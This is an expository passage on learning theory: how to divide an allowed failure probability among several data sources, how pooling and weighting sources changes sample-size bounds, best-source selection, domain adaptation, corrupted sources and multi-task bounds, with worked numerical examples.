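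Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed this gap with an algorithm that needs only order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. An earlier algorithm by Hans Simon had come close, reducing the logarithm to a very slowly growing function. Much simpler algorithms now achieve the same order. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved it for the following method:

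1. Split the examples into three equal parts.
2. On each part, choose any classifier from H that makes no mistakes there.
3. Predict by majority vote of the three.

The vote is wrong only where at least two of the classifiers are wrong. On the circle, each classifier may fail at a point missing from its own third of the data, so the vote can fail at a point only if that point is missing from at least two of the three independent thirds.

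The majority vote usually lies outside H, since a vote of three half-planes need not be a half-plane. Uniform convergence over H therefore does not directly apply to the vote's held-out loss. A developer can estimate that loss by treating the finished vote as one fixed model and scoring it on 738 fresh examples. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem is again very large. With a constant of 10⁷, the theorem requires 2.6 billion examples for d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, whereas Portier's bound requires 2,120 for any classifier without errors.

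The ghost sample also shows what voting gains. Take n pairs of examples and choose one from each pair at random for training. Seeing which of the 2n examples the trained classifier gets wrong may let us guess which ones it was trained on. By Sauer's lemma, if the algorithm picks a classifier from H, these errors reveal at most about d ln n units of information about the choice. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, construct a majority vote of five classifiers that reveals only order d units in the realizable setting. The average population loss is at most twice the average training loss plus 3/n times this information, which gives the optimal order d/n.

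When the best classifier in H has a substantial loss, uniform convergence is already as good as possible, up to constants. Choosing the classifier with the lowest training loss requires order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples to come within ε of the best, and no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. Between the two extremes, the lowest possible excess over the best loss L* is of order

√(L* · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

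Choosing the classifier with the lowest training loss can multiply the part of the first term that contains d by up to √(ln(1/L*)), and the part of the second that contains d by up to ln(n/d). In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues constructed the first algorithm that achieves the optimal order for every L*, without needing L* or δ as inputs. Their proof bounds the errors made when predicting each example's label from all the others, rather than comparing training and population loss for every classifier in H. The constant in their theorem is 2 × 10⁸.

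Some problems are learnable even though uniform convergence gives no useful guarantee. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) covers three settings in which uniform convergence is provably suboptimal, including classification with more than two labels and classification with partial classifiers, which are undefined on some inputs. For example, a half-space with a margin makes no prediction close to its boundary. Choosing the partial classifier with the lowest training loss may fail however many examples there are. But Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the best partial classifier using order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, the same order as for ordinary classes.

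## How should an allowed failure probability be divided among several data sources?

Suppose a weather service wants to know how well a rain classifier works at each of twenty stations. Each station is a data source with its own distribution and population loss, and the service draws an independent sample of n examples from each. It wants a probability of at least 1 − δ that all twenty held-out losses are within ε of their population losses.

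If the guarantee for source k fails with probability at most δ_k, the union bound gives

P(the guarantee holds on all K sources) ≥ 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K)

For twenty guarantees at 95% each, the right-hand side is 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0, which is an uninformative lower bound. The true probability may also be low. If each guarantee fails independently with probability exactly 5%, all twenty hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so with 738 examples per station and population losses of 1/2, each guarantee fails only about 0.7% of the time. Even then, the probability that all twenty hold is only about 0.87.

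We can instead treat δ as a budget and give each source a share of it. With equal shares of δ/K, the shares add up to δ, and one fixed model needs

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

examples from each source. This is the same formula as for K models on one sample, because the union bound only counts the events that could go wrong. For M fixed models on K sources, the logarithm becomes ln(2MK/δ).

The table gives the number of examples per source for ε = δ = 0.05. The last column uses the 1971 theorem, which covers every classifier in the class on every source.

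| Sources K | One fixed model | Class of VC dimension 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 407,900 |
| 20 | 1,337 | 418,300 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 431,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 455,700 |

Going from one source to twenty raises the required number of examples by 81% for one fixed model but by only 2.5% for the class. In both formulas, dividing δ by K adds ln K to a logarithm, and ln 20 is about 3.0. This is a large addition to the single-model logarithm, ln 40 or 3.7, but a small one to the class's d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ), which is 127.5. For the class, multiplying 3.0 by 8/ε² gives about 9,600 more examples, and the total increase is 10,400 because n also appears inside the logarithm.

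The increase looks small partly because the theorem is loose. The sharp requirement is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so ln K should be compared with d rather than with d ln n. If we remove the slack from the theorem's figure as before, one source needs 200 × (10 + 4.4) examples and each of twenty sources needs 200 × (10 + 7.4), about a fifth more.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) splits the allowed failure probability δ between the combined clean data and the individual sources. There are N data sets from one distribution, and an adversary has corrupted fewer than half of them. Half of δ covers the combined data from the clean sources, and each of the N individual sources gets δ/(2N). If the adversary can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the set of clean sources depends on the samples,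 so the first half of δ has to cover every set that could remain. With 15 clean sources out of 20, there are 15,504 such sets, which adds ln 15,504, or about 9.6, to the logarithm in the bound for the combined data.

### Does independence help?

The union bound ignores the fact that the samples are independent. If each guarantee fails independently with probability q, all K hold with probability (1 − q)^K. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives the exact share

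q = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K)

For K = 20 and δ = 0.05, each source's allowed failure probability is 0.00256 instead of 0.0025. The requirement for one fixed model falls from 1,337 examples per source to 1,333. For the class of VC dimension 10, it falls by about 80 examples out of 418,000.

The two shares are close because the union bound overcounts only when two or more sources fail together. Twenty sources form 190 pairs, and each pair fails together with probability 0.0025², so the overcount is only about 0.0012 out of 0.05. The union bound was much looser for similar models on one sample because those models tend to fail together. At δ = 0.05, the exact share is at most 2.6% larger than δ/K for any number of independent sources, so using it reduces the sample needed for one fixed model by at most about five examples per source.

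The union bound also covers samples that overlap. For example, two hospitals may share patients, so that the same record appears in both samples. As long as each sample is i.i.d. from its own source, each guarantee fails with probability at most its share, and the shares still add up to δ. The product formula can be wrong in this case. If twenty guarantees each failed with probability 0.00256 but never two at once, at least one would fail with probability 0.0512, which exceeds δ = 0.05.

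### Unequal shares

An equal split can be wasteful when the developer needs more accuracy on some sources than on others. Suppose source k needs

n_k = a_k + b_k ln(1/δ_k)

examples. For one fixed model and accuracy ε_k, b_k is 1/(2ε_k²) and a_k is b_k ln 2. We want the split of δ with the smallest total number of examples. Let B be the sum of all the b_k, and let p_k = b_k/B and q_k = δ_k/δ. The p_k add up to 1, and so do the q_k.

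1. The total is Σa_k + B ln(1/δ) + B Σp_k ln(1/q_k). Only the last term depends on the split.
2. We can write Σp_k ln(1/q_k) as Σp_k ln(1/p_k) + Σp_k ln(p_k/q_k). The first part is the entropy of the p_k, which does not depend on the split. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the p_k from the q_k.
3. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σp_k ln(q_k/p_k) is at most Σ(q_k − p_k) = 0. The KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when every q_k equals p_k. The best split is δ_k = δb_k/B.
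4. With equal shares, Σp_k ln(1/q_k) is ln K. The best split therefore saves B times (ln K minus the entropy), which is B times the KL divergence of the p_k from the uniform distribution.

Suppose a developer scores one fixed model on two sources, with an overall failure probability of δ = 0.05, and needs an accuracy of 0.01 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Then b₁ = 5,000 and b₂ = 50, so the first source should get 100 times as much of δ as the second.

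| Split | δ₁ | δ₂ | Examples, source 1 | Examples, source 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.025 | 0.025 | 21,911 | 220 | 22,131 |
| Best | 0.0495 | 0.0005 | 18,495 | 416 | 18,911 |

Under the best split, the second source needs almost twice as many examples, but this adds only 196, while the first source needs 3,416 fewer. Scoring the model on each source separately, with the full δ = 0.05 for both, would take 18,630 examples, so the joint guarantee adds only about 280 under the best split.

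The best split replaces ln K with the entropy, which is at most ln K. With one source at ε = 0.01 and nineteen at ε = 0.1, the entropy is 0.91, compared with ln 20 = 3.0, so the total falls from about 39,800 examples to 27,400. If an example from source k costs c_k, the same derivation shows that the total cost is lowest when δ_k is proportional to c_k b_k.

The a_k do not affect the split. In the 1971 theorem, b_k is about 8/ε_k², and the VC dimension affects a_k but has almost no effect on b_k. So if two sources need the same accuracy, a developer should split δ about equally between them, even when one uses a simple class and the other a complicated one.

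The best split is different when the developer already has the samples and wants the smallest ε that holds on every source. For one fixed model, this is the ε at which the failure probabilities 2 exp(−2n_kε²) add up to δ. With δ = 0.05, 1,000 examples from one source and 10,000 from another, ε is 0.043. The smaller source gets almost all of δ, because the larger source's failure probability is close to zero at this ε. Equal shares would give an ε of 0.047.

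### When the number of sources is not known in advance

If new stations keep joining the network, the service can't divide δ by a final K. It can give the k-th source the share

δ_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the shares of the first K sources add up to δ(1 − 1/(K+1)), which is below δ for every K.

The logarithm in the k-th source's sample-size bound then grows by about 2 ln k instead of ln K. For one fixed model with ε = δ = 0.05, the first station needs 877 examples and the twentieth needs 1,946. The first twenty together need about 32,300, compared with 26,740 if the service had known there would be exactly twenty. The thousandth station needs 3,502 examples, compared with 2,120 under equal shares for a thousand stations.

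Shares that shrink more slowly reduce the logarithmic term in the bound for late sources, but the shares must have a finite sum. Shares proportional to 1/k would add only ln k to that term, but their sum over all k is infinite. Shares proportional to 1/(k ln²(k+1)) have a finite sum and add about ln k + 2 ln ln k for large k, plus a constant.

A similar schedule lets a developer check the same sources repeatedly as data comes in. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) uses a failure probability proportional to δ/(Kt²) for each of K sources after t examples. The sum over all sources and all t stays below δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within its margin at every step, and the procedure can stop at any time.

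### Why the tail of the bound matters

Dividing δ by K adds little to the required sample size only if that size depends on δ through ln(1/δ). With Chebyshev's inequality, the required size is proportional to 1/δ, so dividing δ by K multiplies it by K, just as covering K models on one sample does.

A standard textbook bound is even more sensitive. UBC's *More on VC dimensions* (2022), a set of lecture slides, gives Theorem 6.11 of *Understanding Machine Learning*, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every h in H is at most

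(4 + √(ln Π(2n))) / (δ√(2n))

The proof bounds the mean of the largest gap and then applies Markov's inequality: a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Since δ multiplies √n in the bound, dividing δ by K requires K² times as many examples to keep the same bound, plus some more because ln Π(2n) grows with n.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the four bounds compare as follows:

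| Bound | Examples for one source | Examples per source for twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one fixed model | 738 | 1,337 |
| Chebyshev, one fixed model | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 1971 theorem, d = 10 | 408,000 | 418,000 |
| Theorem 6.11, d = 10 | 22.5 million | 11.6 billion |

Theorem 6.11 has a short proof and is a reasonable way to show uniform convergence for a single source at a fixed δ, but it is a poor choice for a developer who needs the same guarantee on many sources.

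### Repeating a procedure to make it more reliable

A developer who has only a bound whose tail decays slowly can still get a logarithmic dependence on δ by splitting the sample into groups, calculating the average loss in each, and taking the median of these averages. Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* describes this method for a single mean.

With nine groups, the median can be off by more than ε only if at least five of the nine averages are. If each average is off with probability at most 0.1, independently of the others, this happens with probability at most 0.0009. By Chebyshev's inequality, 1,000 examples per group are enough for the 0.1 bound when ε = 0.05. So 9,000 examples per source keep the failure probability below 0.0025, the share allowed for each of twenty sources. Applying Chebyshev's inequality directly to the average of all the examples from a source would require 40,000.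 The number of groups needed grows only in proportion to ln(1/δ).

The method also works for a whole class, because if at least five of the nine groups have accurate averages for every h in H, the median for every h is accurate. By Theorem 6.11, this takes nine groups of about 5.2 million examples, or 47 million per source, instead of 11.6 billion. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the 1971 theorem are still better. Medians are more useful for unbounded losses, where a developer may know a bound on the variance but cannot use Hoeffding's inequality.

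Repetition is even more effective when one success is enough. Suppose each run of a learning algorithm uses an independent sample and produces a good classifier with probability 1/2. If a developer runs it twenty times on one source and needs only one good classifier, the probability of failure is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A developer who runs it once on each of twenty sources and needs a good classifier for all of them has that same small probability of success.

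The developer still has to find out which run succeeded. For δ = 0.05, the following procedure is enough:

1. Run the algorithm six times, each time on a fresh sample. All six runs fail with probability 1/64, which is below δ/2.
2. Score the six classifiers on a separate held-out set of 1,235 examples. By the finite-class bound, all six held-out losses are within 0.05 of their population losses with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
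3. Keep the classifier with the lowest held-out loss. With probability at least 95%, its population loss is at most 0.1 above that of a good classifier.

Step 1 requires the six runs to use independent samples. If they all used the same sample, they could all fail together half the time. The union bound does not help here because it limits the probability that at least one run fails, and the developer needs the probability that all of them fail.

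A developer who wants a good classifier for each of twenty sources can combine both ideas by running the procedure on every source with an allowed failure probability of 0.0025. This takes ten runs per source instead of six, because the number of runs grows with log₂(K/δ).

### When is the extra ln K unavoidable?

A developer who has to estimate all K losses cannot avoid the extra ln K. *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (Canetti, Even and Goldreich, 1994) proved that estimating a single mean takes at least order ln(1/δ)/ε² examples in the worst case. With independent samples and a separate estimate for each source, the probability that all K estimates are accurate is the product of the individual probabilities. For this product to reach 1 − δ, at least half of the sources must have failure probabilities of at most about 2δ/K. Each of these sources then needs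 order ln(K/δ)/ε² examples.

We can check this with coin-flip labels, for which every population loss is 1/2. By the normal approximation, a joint guarantee with ε = δ = 0.05 takes about 384 examples for one source, 910 per source for twenty sources, and 1,640 per source for a thousand. Hoeffding's inequality requires more in each case, but these figures show that the number needed per source grows with the number of sources K even without that inequality.

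Blais and Brody (2019), in *Optimal Separation and Strong Direct Sum for Randomized Query Complexity*, proved a similar result for algorithms that read bits of an input and make random choices. Suppose an algorithm must compute the same yes-or-no function on K separate inputs, with overall failure probability at most δ. A simple method is to solve each input with failure probability δ/K. For every function and every δ up to 1/20, no algorithm can reduce the average number of bits read by more than a constant factor compared with this method. *A Strong Direct Sum Theorem for Distributional Query Complexity* (2024) gives a much simpler argument, but its bound is weaker by a factor of order ln K.

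For some functions, reducing the failure probability from 1/3 to δ/K takes only a constant factor more queries, so K inputs do not always require K ln K times as many queries as one. But Blais and Brody constructed a function for which this reduction takes a factor of order ln(K/δ) more queries, so the extra logarithm is unavoidable in general.

The answer also depends on what the developer wants to know about the sources. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, studied yes-or-no facts that an algorithm can query repeatedly, where each answer is wrong with some constant probability. One such fact might be whether a model's loss on a given source is above some limit, with a small batch of examples providing each noisy answer. With K sources and an allowed failure probability of δ, order K ln(1/δ) queries are enough to find out whether the loss is above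 the limit on at least one source. Finding out whether it is above the limit on at least half of them requires order K ln(K/δ) queries.

For the first question, the algorithm can recheck the stations that seem to be above the limit. Each round of checks removes most of the false alarms, so later rounds cover few stations and add little work. For the second question, the count may be so close to half that one wrong answer changes the result, so the algorithm must classify nearly every station correctly.

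### Finding the best source without estimating them all

Finding the source on which a model does best is also possible without the extra ln K. In a simple approach, the developer takes (2/ε²) ln(K/δ) examples from every source and picks the one with the lowest held-out loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, its population loss is within ε of the lowest. Even-Dar and colleagues remove the ln K with an algorithm called median elimination:

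1. Start with an accuracy of ε₁ = ε/4 and a failure probability of δ₁ = δ/2.
2. Take (4/ε₁²) ln(3/δ₁) examples from each source, and discard the half with the higher held-out losses.
3. Multiply the accuracy by 3/4, halve the failure probability, and repeat with the remaining sources until only one is left.

In each round, the algorithm only has to keep some source that is nearly as good as the best one remaining, so it can misjudge many sources without failing. In the first round, the best source looks worse than it is by more than ε₁/2 with probability at most δ₁/3. If this does not happen, each source that is more than ε₁ worse than the best one looks better than it with probability at most δ₁/3. The expected fraction of sources that do so is at most δ₁/3, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that at least half of all sources do so is at most 2δ₁/3. The round therefore fails with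 probability at most δ₁, without a union bound over the K sources.

The accuracies of all the rounds add up to at most ε, and the failure probabilities to at most δ. Later rounds need more examples per source, but the number of sources halves each time, so each round uses about 8/9 as many examples as the one before, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. The total number of examples is of order K ln(1/δ)/ε².

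Feige and colleagues describe a similar scheme for a sports tournament, in which teams play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. The better team wins each game with some fixed probability above 1/2. Later rounds are more reliable, but because they involve fewer teams, the whole tournament takes only about three games per team. Repeating every game of an ordinary knockout tournament often enough to trust all the results would take order ln K games per team.

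Median elimination has such large constants that it rarely needs fewer examples than the simple approach. For twenty sources and ε = δ = 0.05, the simple approach takes about 96,000 examples in total, while the first round of median elimination alone takes 2.45 million. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, calculate that the simple approach needs fewer examples for any number of sources below 2¹⁵⁰⁰. When the number of sources K is very large and δ is at least 1/K, their algorithm needs about K ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) examples, as many as it would take to estimate each loss separately without dividing δ. But below 100,000 sources, their algorithm also uses the simple approach.

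These algorithms avoid the ln K only because they use earlier results to decide where to sample next. *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues, 2013) proves that any method that takes the same number of examples from every source cannot avoid the ln K when looking for the single best source.

### Covering every level of loss at once

A developer can also divide δ among groups of classifiers on one source. Kontorovich and Larsen do this for half-planes through the origin. They sort the classifiers into bands by population loss: 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. To cover all bands at once, they give the i-th band δ/(i(i+1)). The ln ln n term in their bound comes from this division.

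Only about log₂ n bands need their own share, because a single guarantee can cover all classifiers with a loss below 1/n. With 10,000 examples there are 14 bands, and the smallest share is δ/210, which adds 5.3 to ln(1/δ) for that band. In general, the added term is of order ln ln n.

For the general first-order bound over a class of VC dimension d, the same split increases the bound by at most a constant factor. The bound for the i-th band already contains a term of about d ln(2^i), which grows in proportion to i, while the smaller share of the failure probability adds only about 2 ln i. The bound for half-planes through the origin has no such term to dominate the addition.

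Kontorovich and Larsen proved in 2026 that the ln ln n is unavoidable, and not the result of a wasteful use of the union bound. They place equally likely inputs evenly around a circle, choose one half-plane to be always right, and consider others whose boundaries are rotated from it by B points, B² points, B³ points and so on, for some large constant B. Each of these half-planes is wrong wherever the previous one is, and also on a much larger set of new points.

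There are order ln n such sets, and the numbers of sampled examples in them are almost independent. A single count usually falls within a standard deviation or two of its mean. Among order ln n counts, however, at least one is likely to be too low by order √(ln ln n) standard deviations. Each set is so much larger than all the earlier ones combined that their fluctuations cannot make up for the shortfall. With at least some constant probability, there is therefore a half-plane whose held-out loss is below its population loss by at least order

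√(L̂(h) · ln ln n / n)

For a single band and a fixed δ, the gap is of order √(L̂(h)/n) + 1/n. Kontorovich and Larsen believe this is the first proof that a guarantee for all levels of loss at once sometimes has to be looser than a guarantee for one level.

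## When do several sources reduce the number of examples needed from each?

Giving each of twenty weather stations its own guarantee raises the number of examples needed per station. The number falls when examples from one station are also evidence about the others. In the simplest case, K samples of n examples all come from one population, so a developer can pool them into one sample of N = Kn examples and apply the earlier bounds with N in place of n. The deviation term is proportional to 1/√N, up to logarithms, so pooling divides it by about √K. One fixed model still needs 738 examples in total at ε = δ = 0.05, but each of the twenty stations needs to supply only 37.

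### Averages over different sources

If the stations have different weather, they have different population losses. The developer can still estimate a weighted loss

L_w(h) = w₁L₁(h) + … + w_K L_K(h)

where L_k(h) is the population loss on source k and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. A weather service might weight each station by the number of people who live nearby. The estimate L̂_w(h) is the same weighted average of the held-out losses, with n_k examples from source k.

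Hoeffding's inequality requires the examples to be independent, but they can come from different distributions. For a sum of independent terms, it bounds the probability of an error of at least ε by 2 exp(−2ε²/R), where R adds up the squared widths of the terms' ranges. Each example from source k contributes its loss times w_k/n_k, so the n_k examples together add n_k(w_k/n_k)² = w_k²/n_k to R. This gives

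P(|L̂_w(h) − L_w(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2 n_eff ε²), where n_eff = 1 / Σ(w_k²/n_k)

an inequality that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove in *A theory of learning from different domains*. The effective sample size n_eff is the number of examples from a single source that would give the same bound.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

1 = (Σ w_k)² = (Σ (w_k/√n_k) · √n_k)² ≤ Σ(w_k²/n_k) · Σ n_k = N/n_eff

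so n_eff is at most N. The two are equal exactly when n_k is proportional to w_k, which gives every example the same weight.

If one station has 10,000 examples, another has 100, and each gets weight 1/2, then n_eff is only 396. Unlimited data from the first station would raise it to 400, while 100 more examples from the second would raise it to 784. With equal weights, n_eff is K times the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, which depends mostly on the smallest samples.

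The developer could instead weight the stations by their sample sizes, which gives an n_eff of 10,100 but changes the loss being estimated. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, argue that the choice should depend on the application. Equal weights make sense if the sources are customers who should all get good service, and weights proportional to sample size if the sources are products, the examples are sales, and the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible overall.

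### The same bound for a whole class

The ghost-sample proof also works for weighted losses if we swap each example only with a ghost example from its own source, because the two have the same distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original method, which puts all the points in a random order, would not be valid here because it would mix examples from different sources.

In the swapping step, each pair from source k now contributes a term between −w_k/n_k and w_k/n_k. The squared widths add up to 4/n_eff, and the rest of the proof gives

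P(some h in H has |L̂_w(h) − L_w(h)| > ε) ≤ 4Π(2N) exp(−n_eff ε²/8)

With equal weights and equal sample sizes, n_eff = N, and the bound is the same as in the 1971 theorem for a single sample of N examples. In *Learning from Multiple Sources*, Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008) state the bound for pooled samples with the same constants and note that the standard proof needs only minor changes.

The saving is large compared with a separate guarantee for every station. For twenty stations and ε = δ = 0.05, the numbers of examples per station are:

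| Guarantee | One fixed model | Class of VC dimension 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over the stations | 37 | 20,400 |
| Loss at every station | 1,337 | 418,300 |

### What a small average can hide

The guarantee for the average is much weaker than the guarantee for every station. Suppose a model's held-out loss is 0.2 at one station and 0.3 at another, while its population losses are 0.3 and 0.2. The average is exactly right because the errors cancel, but each station's estimate is off by 0.1. With 37 examples from each of twenty stations, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average is within 0.05 of its population value, but combining it with the union bound only guarantees that every station's estimate is within 0.30 of its population loss.

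The loss at one source can also be high even when the average loss is estimated accurately. If a model's average population loss over twenty equally weighted stations is 0.05, it could be wrong on every example from one station and on none from the other nineteen. In general, the loss on source k can be as large as L_w(h)/w_k, which is K times the average when the weights are equal.

Zakerinia and Lampert avoid cancellation by adding up a nonnegative measure of each source's gap. For one fixed model, their theorem implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

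Σ n_k · kl(L̂_k, L_k) ≤ ln(1/δ) + Σ ln(2√n_k)

Here kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are L̂_k and L_k. It is at least twice the squared gap between these probabilities, so the inequality bounds the root-mean-square gap over the sources. With 37 examples from each of twenty stations, the bound is 0.19. Without more examples from each station, the bound stays above 0.18 however many stations are added, because each one adds its own term to the right-hand side.

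### Borrowing data for one target source

A developer may care about only one source, the target, but want to use others because the target has little data. Adding sources reduces the sampling error but brings in examples that may not resemble the target's.

Crammer and colleagues analyse this trade-off for sources that have the same distribution of inputs but different labelling rules, with no noise in the labels. Let Δ_i be a known upper limit on the probability that source i and the target give an input different labels. Number the sources from the most to the least similar, starting with the target as source 1. The developer pools the first k samples, which contain N_k examples in total, and picks the classifier ĥ_k in H with the lowest training loss on them. The main theorem for classification states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k from 1 to K,

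L₁(ĥ_k) ≤ min L₁(h) + 2 Σ (n_i/N_k) Δ_i + √(32(d ln(2eN_k/d) + ln(8K/δ)) / N_k)

where the minimum is over H and the sum is over the first k sources. The proof has three steps:

1. If a classifier is wrong on a target example, then either it is also wrong under source i's labelling rule or the two rules disagree. Its target loss is therefore at most its loss on source i plus Δ_i. Averaging over the k sources, the target loss is at most the pooled loss plus the average mismatch, Σ(n_i/N_k)Δ_i.
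2. By uniform convergence, the pooled population loss of ĥ_k is at most two deviation terms above that of any other classifier in H, including the one that is best for the target.
3. By the argument in step 1, the pooled loss of that best classifier is at most its target loss plus the average mismatch. This is why the average mismatch appears twice in the bound.

Suppose twenty stations have 100,000 examples each, and H has VC dimension 10. With only the target's data, the bound allows ĥ₁ to be up to 0.194 worse than the best classifier in H. Pooling all twenty samples reduces the square-root term to 0.049. If each of the other nineteen stations differs from the target on 5% of inputs, the mismatch term is 0.095, so pooling lowers the total to 0.144. If they differ on 10%, the total is 0.239, and the bound is smaller with the target's data alone.

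The best number of sources also depends on how much data the target has. Crammer and colleagues simulated 100 sources with different sample sizes. According to the bound, sources with plenty of data should use data from only a few close neighbours, while sources with little data should use data from more distant ones.

Ben-David and colleagues allow the inputs to have different distributions too, and the labels to be noisy. Their bound has two measures of mismatch for each source k:

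- λ_k is the lowest sum of target loss and source loss that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large if no classifier works well on both.
- D_k is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and on target inputs. (Ben-David and colleagues define their divergence as twice this number.)

For weights fixed in advance, let ĥ be the classifier with the lowest weighted training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss on the target T satisfies

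L_T(ĥ) ≤ min L_T(h) + 2g + 2 Σ w_k(λ_k + D_k)

where g is the deviation term for the weighted loss. The ghost-sample bound above gives g = √(8(d ln(2eN/d) + ln(4/δ))/n_eff). The published multi-source theorem has a g about a quarter as large, with the constants of the false formula that puts Π(n) directly into Hoeffding's inequality. The same paper's theorem for one source and one target has the larger constants, which are the safer choice.

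The developer can estimate D_k without labels, for example by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, although computing it exactly is intractable for linear classifiers. Estimating λ_k requires labelled target data, which the developer lacks. The term λ_k can also be large when the source and target are identical. In that case, if noise keeps every classifier's loss at 0.1 or more, λ_k is at least 0.2, and a bound based on that source alone adds at least 0.4 to the lowest achievable loss.

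A second version of the theorem compares the target with the weighted mixture of sources instead of with each source separately. This helps if, for example, the target is half coastal and half inland, and each source is entirely coastal or entirely inland. The mixture can then resemble the target closely even though no single source does.

The bound also shows when the developer should stop using other sources. Consider one source and one target, and write A for λ + D. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound depends on √(d/n_eff) + (1 − w)A, where w is the weight on the target. If the developer starts with w = 1 and moves a small weight t to the source, the first term falls by about t√(d/n_T), where n_T is the number of target examples. The second term rises by tA. Using the source therefore pays only if

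n_T < d/A²

In an example based on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, Ben-David and colleagues take d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, so the limit is about 3,130 target examples. With more target examples than that, using even unlimited source data would make the bound worse. Their experiments used reviews of clothing as the target and reviews of other products as sources. The bounds were too loose to predict the error, but the weights that minimised them also gave low test error.

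### Can the data show which sources are useful?

The bounds above take the similarity of the sources as given. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, studied algorithms without this information, assuming that all sources have the same best classifier but differ in how informative their examples are. They proved that for a fixed n, no such algorithm can guarantee an error that keeps improving as the number of sources grows. If the developer knows how the sources rank by distance from the target, a simple procedure is close to optimal.

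In the construction, a good source always gives the same input with its correct label. A noisy source usually gives other inputs, but occasionally all n of its examples are, by chance, that input with the wrong label. If there are enough noisy sources, this happens often enough that a learner can't tell which sources are good.

The original proof works only when n, the number of examples per source, is less than 2/β − 1. Here β is between 0 and 1 and is higher when label noise interferes less with learning. For β = 1/2, this allows at most two examples per source. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, removed this limit, so the result now holds for any n and any β strictly between 0 and 1. But their construction still needs a number of sources that grows exponentially with n, so it does not rule out telling good sources from bad ones with twenty stations and thousands of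 examples from each.

### Corrupted sources

Pooling is riskier in the setting of Konstantinov and colleagues, where an adversary has corrupted a fraction α of K datasets drawn from one distribution. They prove that training on the merged data can fail however many examples there are. For any learner that does this, some distribution and adversary lead to a loss above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability greater than 1/20, even though H contains a perfect classifier. If five of twenty sources are corrupted, this bound is about 0.042.

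Their alternative keeps track of which source each example came from:

1. For every pair of samples, find the largest difference between a classifier's losses on the two, over all classifiers in H.
2. Keep a source if this difference is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources.
3. Train on all the examples from the sources that remain.

This requires more than half of the sources to be clean. Clean samples are close to one another by uniform convergence, so they pass the test. A corrupted sample can pass only if it is close to at least one clean sample, so including one that passes does little harm.

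Konstantinov and colleagues show that if the deviation term for one source is s, the excess loss is at most about 2s/√((1 − α)K) + 6αs, ignoring changes in the logarithms. The bound for training on one clean source is 2s. With one corrupted source out of twenty, the method's bound is 0.76s, so the same guarantee needs about a seventh as many examples from each source. With five corrupted sources, the bound is 2.02s, which is no better than for one clean source. Adding more sources cannot remove the second term. Some dependence on α is unavoidable, because an adversary can cause any method a loss of order α/n with constant probability, regardless of K.

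### Separate models with shared features

Pooling produces one model for all the sources. But different stations may need different models that share something, such as a few useful combinations of measurements. Multi-task learning trains these models together and treats each source as a task.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) represents the shared part by a family of hypothesis classes. The developer picks one class H from the family for all K tasks, then one classifier from H for each task. The inputs form a table with K rows, where row k holds n inputs for task k. Baxter's growth function Π(K, n) is the largest number of ways the family can label such a table. Each labelling uses a single H, but can use a different classifier from H for each row. The dimension function d(K) is the largest n for which the family can label some table in all 2^(Kn) ways.

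If the family contains only one class of VC dimension d, the rows are independent, so Π(K, n) = Π(n)^K and d(K) = d. If every class in the family contains a single classifier, all tasks have to use the same one, and d(K) is d/K rounded down. For families with some shared and some separate parts, d(K) falls between these two values.

K classifiers can be treated as one classifier whose input is a task number together with an example. The bound for equally weighted sources then applies directly. The probability that the average held-out loss is more than ε away from the average population loss, for some choice of H and its K classifiers, is at most

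4Π(K, 2n) exp(−Knε²/8)

Baxter proved a one-sided version with 64 in place of 8, and derived from it that

n ≥ (88/ε²) · (2d(K) ln(22/ε) + ln(4/δ)/K)

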